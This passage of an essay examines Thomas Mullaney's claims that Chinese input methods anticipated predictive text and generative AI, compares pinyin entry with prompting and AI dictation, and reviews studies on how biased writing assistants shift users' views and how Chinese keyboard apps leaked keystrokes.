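In *Handling Chinese Characters on Computers*, Unger (2024) of Ohio State University compares this passage to a puff piece for China's Belt and Road Initiative. He objects that the list mixes unrelated things. Software that joins letters deals with output and has little to do with input, while autocompletion and predictive text concern input, but not only Chinese input. He sees no evidence that any item on the list would have gone undeveloped without Chinese IMEs. That doesn't settle whether the techniques came from Chinese computing,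 since a technique can originate there even if somebody else would have invented it later.

Moser complains that Mullaney presents a collaboration as a contest. Engineers in many countries worked on the problem and built on one another's results, as Mullaney's own research shows. Mullaney says much the same in Sixth Tone's *Decoding the Chinese Computer* (2025), where he denies that his book is about Chinese engineers struggling against the West.

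The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people in China influenced how computers handle Chinese. Personal computers exported to China in the 1980s did not work with Chinese until people there modified them, and Apple and Microsoft later built such changes into their systems, according to Computer History Museum's *Creating the Chinese Computer* (2024). Without those modifications, the machines would have been of little use to most people in China. This history doesn't show where the suggestions on English phone keyboards came from.

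### A Tang verse and a Shakespeare sonnet

To show how much Chinese gains from prediction, Mullaney uses the Tang poet Wang Wei's line 下马饮君酒 ("I dismount from my horse and offer you wine"). The full pinyin is *xiama yin jun jiu*, but a user with a cloud-based IME can probably get the whole line by entering *xmyjj*, the first letter of each syllable. He then invites readers to try the same in English with *sicttasdtamlamt*, the initials of the first two lines of the Shakespeare sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" An English word processor will almost certainly fail to turn them into the lines.

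Moser attributes the difference to the small number of possible syllables in Chinese. By his count, about 36 pinyin spellings begin with C, while 35,000 to 40,000 English words do. This can't be the whole explanation, because he is comparing syllables with words. The program has to find characters, and each of those 36 spellings can stand for many of them. Peter Cyrus, commenting under the review, also doubts that the technique is impossible in English, since context would usually show which words a short code stood for.

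The Shakespeare string is also more severely abbreviated than *xmyjj*. It keeps 15 of 63 letters, less than a quarter, because a long word such as *temperate* gets only one letter, while *xmyjj* keeps five of the 14 letters in the pinyin, more than a third. Mullaney acknowledges that *xmyjj* works mainly because the line is famous, and Moser points out that with an obscure poem the user would have to fall back on ordinary pinyin.

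Moser tried the sonnet in Google's search box and got the first line after seven keystrokes and the second after one more, a T. One short line of Wang Wei had taken five, so Moser reasonably concludes that the results are in the same range. English text evidently allows the same shortcut when the software has stored the poem. Mullaney can say that Chinese cloud input works wherever the user is writing, not just in a search box, but that difference comes from what companies chose to build.

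Another of Mullaney's examples has the same problem. A scholar types the start of a well-known poem, accepts the rest and so reaches between 300 and 1,800 characters a minute. This measures how fast somebody can retrieve an existing text, which would be even faster by copying and pasting.

A better argument that Chinese gains more is that prediction removes work the user can't otherwise avoid. Someone who enters *dian* has to choose a character, and without good ranking may have to scroll through several menus to find it. In English, someone who types *shop* has already finished the word, so a suggestion could only have saved a few letters. By this reasoning, pinyin users gain a great deal from prediction, but largely because pinyin gives them more to resolve.

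Fast character input also does not have to involve prediction, as Wubi shows. Unger describes how Yamada Hisao and his colleagues at the University of Tokyo, in research during the 1970s and 1980s, gave every Japanese character an arbitrary code of two or three keys, unrelated to its sound or shape. Typists who memorised the codes typed faster with them than with any other method, and learning them took about as long as learning to touch-type English. People without that training need the program to predict accurately.

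### How many people write this way

Mullaney said at the Computer History Museum in June 2024 that 51 percent of the world's population uses computers in ways their designers never intended. In the Sixth Tone interview he speaks once of more than half of the global population and elsewhere of more than half of computer users, which are quite different numbers. Neither is the number of people who write by retrieval. People writing Arabic also use computers in a way the first designers didn't plan for. But they are still typing in the essay's strict sense, as are people writing Korean, because the software only changes the shapes of the letters.

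Mullaney doesn't think English has changed in the same way. In the passages of his 2024 book that Moser quotes, he calls hypography "the global norm" but says that in English it remains "a hyperspecialized practice", confined to areas such as court stenography. He writes that English speakers can treat autocompletion and predictive text as optional. He told Sixth Tone that the English-speaking world isn't ready to embrace a new way of entering text, and he predicted that people would end up typing on imaginary QWERTY keyboards in virtual reality. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's idea that typing is dying everywhere. Moser thinks Mullaney underrates the change, because autocompletion has become standard in English too.

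People don't always use the suggestions they see. In 2019 Google said that Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in Gmail, was saving people more than a billion characters of typing a week. Gmail had about 1.5 billion users, so this averaged less than one character per user a week, although many of them didn't yet have the feature.

Suggestions don't reliably make English writers faster, either. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin and colleagues (2019) had about 37,000 volunteers copy sentences on their phones, at an average of 36 words a minute. People who used autocorrection tended to be faster, while people who picked suggested words tended to be slower. This is only a correlation, and slow typists may have more reason to pick suggestions. But Quinn and Zhai (2016) found a similar effect in *A Cost-Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, an experiment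 in which they controlled how often suggestions appeared. When suggestions appeared more often, people pressed fewer keys and liked the keyboard better, but took longer on average. Reading a suggestion and deciding whether to accept it took more time than typing the saved keystrokes would have. Autocorrection avoids most of this delay, since the user can keep typing without looking at a list.

Both of those studies tested copying, in which the writer already knows every word. Buschek and colleagues (2021) asked 156 people to compose emails with phrases suggested by GPT-2, an early large language model. Showing several phrases at once gave people ideas but made them less efficient, and non-native English speakers benefited more. The models in today's keyboards are much better, so people probably accept more suggestions. But writers still have to read each suggestion, and for a short English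 word, that may take at least as long as typing the remaining letters.

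## From input methods to language models

"Typing Is Dead" came out in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Large language models already existed, but few people outside the field had used one. To explain the essay in his South China Morning Post column, Alex Lo used a more familiar comparison, the software that guesses words in WhatsApp and Google. Mullaney later made the connection with chatbots.

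Mullaney linked Chinese input to generative AI most directly in 2024, shortly before *The Chinese Computer* appeared. In an interview for IT Brew's *How decades-old computing inputs in China set the stage for generative AI*, he said that Chinese input "absolutely explains and sets the stage for generative AI". He recalled that when ChatGPT was new, people wondered what a prompt was and how to refine one. "Chinese computing has been prompting and prompt engineering for 60 years," he said. He thought nearly all professional programmers use an integrated development environment, an editor that can complete names and commands as they type, and he called this "kind of an input environment".

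"Explains" is the hardest part of this claim to defend. Chinese input methods did use language models decades before ChatGPT, but their designers took the technique from elsewhere. *Generative Input* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Chinese speech-technology company iFLYTEK, cites a 1983 paper by speech-recognition researchers at IBM for the word-counting models that input methods first used. The Transformer, which input methods adopted later, came from Google's research on translation. Ideas seem to have passed mostly from other fields to Chinese input here.

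Others have described the link in stronger and weaker terms. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences wrote that computers were "well on their way" to language-based AI once they began predicting a person's next word or character. In the Sixth Tone interview, interviewer Afra Wang credited Chinese computing with leading to prompt engineering. Zhu writes that Chinese computing's predictive algorithms "anticipated today's large language models", which means only that they came first and worked in a similar way. But Zhu also thinks that Mullaney's book neglects how algorithms generate text and can make the move from input to prediction look inevitable. Cayley finds the resemblance between input methods and prompting striking and "powerfully suggestive". But he cautions that language models work only with text, while people's use of language also involves the body, as in calligraphy, and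 he doesn't know how the two will fit together.

The claim about 60 years of prompting depends on what counts as a prompt. *The Prompt as Practice* (2026) finds three histories in the word: a teacher's assignment, the blinking caret of a command line, and a request to a language model. The essay places prompting between programming and ordinary language. Typing pinyin initials is much closer to code. If any coded entry counts as prompting, people who typed commands at English-language terminals in the 1960s were prompting too, and Chinese computing is not distinctive in this respect.

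### The same message by pinyin and by prompt

Suppose someone wants to send the message 我明天来不了 ("I can't come tomorrow"). The full pinyin has 19 letters, but a good input method may find the sentence from the six initials, *wmtlbl*. The same initials fit 我明天来不来 ("am I coming tomorrow or not?"), which differs only in the last character, and the program may list that sentence first. The user had the right sentence in mind before typing, so they can see the mistake and pick the other candidate.

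Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a polite message canceling plans with a friend. It might write, "I'm so sorry, but something has come up at work and I can't make it tomorrow. Could we meet next week instead?" The user supplied neither the excuse nor the offer to meet next week. They can tell whether the excuse is true because it's about them, although someone in a hurry might send it anyway. If they had also asked whether the friend could get a refund on a train ticket, they couldn't have judged the answer just by reading it.

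Both methods turn a short entry into a longer text that the user accepts or rejects, and the entry then disappears. The friend sees neither *wmtlbl* nor the request to the chatbot. In *hypographic media?*, an essay that draws on conversations with Mullaney, Bashir says that Mullaney counts prompts as hypographic for this reason in the conclusion of *The Chinese Computer*. But Bashir points out that an input method predicts an intention the user already has, while someone prompting a model may never have thought of the words it produces. He also notes that a prompt has a meaning of its own. This fits poorly with Mullaney's definition, in which the symbols serve only to retrieve others. In China, people commonly use an input method to write the prompt itself, so both the prompt and the pinyin letters used to type it are missing from the final text.

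Mullaney told Bashir that "we have hypographic mediums, but no hypographic media". Bashir takes him to mean that people have tools for this kind of writing but no established practice of keeping and reading the entries. He proposes keeping some of them where they would be useful, for instance in teaching. His example is the Princeton historian D. Graham Burnett, who had students work with ChatGPT and read their conversations as serious intellectual work. The proposal makes much more sense for prompts than for pinyin. A teacher can learn what a student understood from the student's questions to a chatbot, but would learn almost nothing from *wmtlbl* that isn't in the finished sentence.

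A program can check pinyin conversion by turning the characters back into pinyin and comparing the result with the keys typed. Ding and colleagues built a check of this kind into their system. If the user enters *woban* and the model starts to read it as *wo-ba-ba*, the program rejects that reading because it would need the letters *wobaba*. The researchers describe conversion as strictly constrained by the input, with fairly definite right answers, unlike open-ended generation. A chatbot's reply can't be checked this way, because countless replies would satisfy a request for a polite message, and no procedure could recover the request from any one of them. In this respect a chatbot is closer to predictive text, which continues from what is already written, than to pinyin conversion, which also has to match the keys.

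Input methods and language models can both reproduce existing text and generate new text. An input method stores the whole line of Wang Wei that *xmyjj* brings up, but it can assemble "I can't come tomorrow" from stored words. A language model can reproduce a famous sonnet that it learned in training, though most of what it writes is new. Cayley quotes the description of a language model as "a database in the form of a neural network", which fits the sonnet better than the invented excuse about work.

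Mullaney made a similar point when he spoke to Cheng in 2025. He argued that everything a digital device can produce has to be in it already, so nobody can type a character that the encoding standard leaves out. This is true of characters and of the fixed set of small pieces from which a language model builds its text. But those pieces combine in far more ways than anyone could store, so it doesn't follow that the sentences were already there in any useful sense.

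The more important difference is how much the user has decided before the text appears. A user who types *wmtlbl* already knows the exact wording and only needs to get the characters onto the screen, while a user who writes the prompt has decided the purpose of the message but left much of its content open.

### Input methods that finish the sentence

Newer input methods fall between these two cases. Ding and colleagues trained one language model to convert keys into characters, suggest the user's next sentence, and rewrite a sentence, for example to make it wittier. The model learns all three tasks the same way, by receiving an instruction and an input and predicting the output one piece at a time. But the tasks differ in what the user knows beforehand. Someone converting keys knows the words, someone asking for a rewrite knows the meaning but not the words, and someone accepting a suggested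 sentence may have known neither.

Models that were good at open-ended writing could still be bad at pinyin. Ding and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was much worse than commercial input methods at converting keystrokes into characters. *Exploring and Adapting Chinese GPT to Pinyin Input Method* had found that a Chinese model in the GPT family handled full pinyin well but initials badly. Its researchers improved the results by giving the model the pinyin as extra context and training it to distinguish between characters that share a pronunciation. These changes strengthened the connection between the keys and the text, which a chatbot doesn't need. Both results are old by the standards of language models, and current models may well do better.

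Since the second half of 2025, Chinese technology companies have put large language models into their input methods and promoted dictation heavily. 钛媒体's *语音输入法，叩响AI世界大门？* names two new products with dictation as a main feature, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen. Tencent also upgraded dictation in its WeChat input method in December 2025. By September 2026, the Doubao input method ran on five operating systems and offered typing with a large model, dictation and automatic tidying of text, according to 爱范儿's *豆包输入法大更新，AI 最自然的入口回到了键盘* (2026). When the reviewer dictated a speech in Cantonese mixed with English, the program kept most of the Cantonese wording instead of turning it into Mandarin, though some details needed correcting by hand. This could matter to people who speak Cantonese better than Mandarin, because pinyin spells only Mandarin.

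Keyboard users of these programs can leave more to the model as well. Doubao's app listing, reproduced by Mergeek, recommends entering long sentences and promises that accuracy "will double". The promise is advertising, but the advice is sensible because each extra syllable gives the model more context for identifying the others.

Tencent went further on 30 November 2026 with Chatterfly, a voice assistant whose slogan amounts to "never use your hands if you can use your mouth". 怪哥 (2026) explains in *腾讯阿里字节，又卷起了一个老登赛道* that older dictation software recorded people's slips and repetitions. The new tools can turn rambling, self-correcting speech into an orderly document, so users no longer have to organise their thoughts first. Chatterfly also answers questions from the web and drafts work reports, meeting minutes and prompts for other AI systems.

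Tidied dictation is probably the best example of the middle ground. The speaker knows what they meant and can recognise a sentence that misstates it. But they haven't chosen the final words, and if the program drops a qualification from a long passage, they may not notice because the result still reads smoothly. A pinyin user is more likely to notice a wrong homophone, because it usually makes the sentence look odd.

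怪哥 cites a market study that counted 854 million active users of third-party input methods on mobile devices in China in July 2026. The figure doesn't show how many of them use the new AI functions.

### What suggestions do to writers

Mullaney's main concern about this kind of writing is power. Once writing means retrieving something from memory, he told Cheng, almost anything can serve as an input, including a face, the way a person walks, or the chemicals in a city's wastewater. Companies and governments do this retrieving, so he thinks the "age of input" favours those that already have data and computing power. He allowed that it might have liberating uses he hadn't seen. He also asked who decides which characters a computer can produce. The evidence that suggestions change people's opinions and that keyboards leak what people write comes from other researchers, and he did not argue either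 point in that conversation.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Five hundred judges then assessed the opinions in the posts. People whose assistant was set up to favour social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone, and an assistant set up to oppose it had a similar effect in the other direction. People's answers to a survey afterwards also moved towards their assistant's side, so the effect can't be explained entirely by people accepting convenient sentences that they didn't believe.

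Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including Jakesch, extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, on topics including standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Again, people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice that it was biased. Warning them about the bias beforehand or telling them afterwards did not reduce the effect. Suggestions that appeared during writing also influenced people more than similar arguments that they only read, so exposure to the arguments was only part of the cause.

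Mor Naaman, the senior author, told Science News that flipping an election could take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The changes in people's views would have to last until polling day and affect how they vote, and a survey at the end of a writing task can't show either.

Nobody in these experiments used a pinyin keyboard. Choosing between 事实 ("fact") and 实施 ("implement") is unlikely to change anyone's politics, because the user already wanted one of them. The results are more relevant to input methods that suggest the next sentence. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) tested one-word suggestions, closer to those on an ordinary phone keyboard, with 414 people writing stories. Suggestions that went against gender stereotypes sometimes led people to write more stories that went against them, but stereotypical stories were still more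 common. The paper also cites earlier evidence that longer suggestions may influence opinions more. This would make sense if people are easiest to influence on matters they haven't yet decided.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how this happens. Writers with an AI assistant spent less effort searching their own memories for ideas and more evaluating and developing the assistant's ideas. Pinyin users also evaluate the candidates a program gives them, but these are ways of writing something they have already thought of.

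Suggestions can also change style. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues had 118 people from India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western and saved them less effort than they saved the Americans. When an Indian participant typed S to begin the name of the actor Shah Rukh Khan, the assistant might suggest Shaquille O'Neal. The writer could see at once that this was wrong, as with a badly ranked pinyin candidate, but it is much harder for people to notice a gradual change in how they describe their own festivals.

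### Where the keystrokes go

Pinyin users also face a more basic risk, because many input methods send their keystrokes over the internet. A cloud service that can find a whole line of poetry from five letters, for example, has to receive those letters. Because a phone can run only a limited prediction model, many keyboards use stronger models on a company's servers, according to *Chinese Keyboard App Vulnerabilities Explained* (2024) by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Citizen Lab's earlier report on Sogou, *Please Do Not Make It Public* (2023), explains that an input method commonly contacts the server when the user enters a long string of syllables and the device has no good match.

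Tencent's Sogou keyboard had more than 450 million monthly users, and the researchers found that its home-made encryption could let an eavesdropper on the network read what people typed. They then examined keyboards from nine companies. Keyboards from eight of them had flaws that could completely reveal users' keystrokes on their way to the server, and up to a billion people could have been affected, according to *敲敲打打*, Citizen Lab's summary of the findings. Standard web encryption would have prevented these leaks while still allowing prediction.

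Citizen Lab reported the vulnerabilities to all eight companies. Most replied, took the problem seriously and fixed it, but some apps, including Honor's keyboard and Tencent's QQ Pinyin, were still vulnerable when Citizen Lab published *The Not-So-Silent Type* in April 2024. The researchers advised people to update their apps and, if they were worried about privacy, to switch to a keyboard that works entirely on the device.

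Better encryption keeps eavesdroppers out, but the company running the server still receives the keystrokes, and AI assistants now give companies another reason to want them. 怪哥 points out that people use the same input method to chat with friends, search for products and write work documents, so with their permission it could be used to gather a great deal of information about what they are doing. An AI assistant could use that information to serve them better. He adds that access to private conversations and business secrets doesn't entitle a company to collect them or reuse them in other products, and he recommends processing more of the data on the device. Doubao already offers offline dictation, though users have to download the model first.
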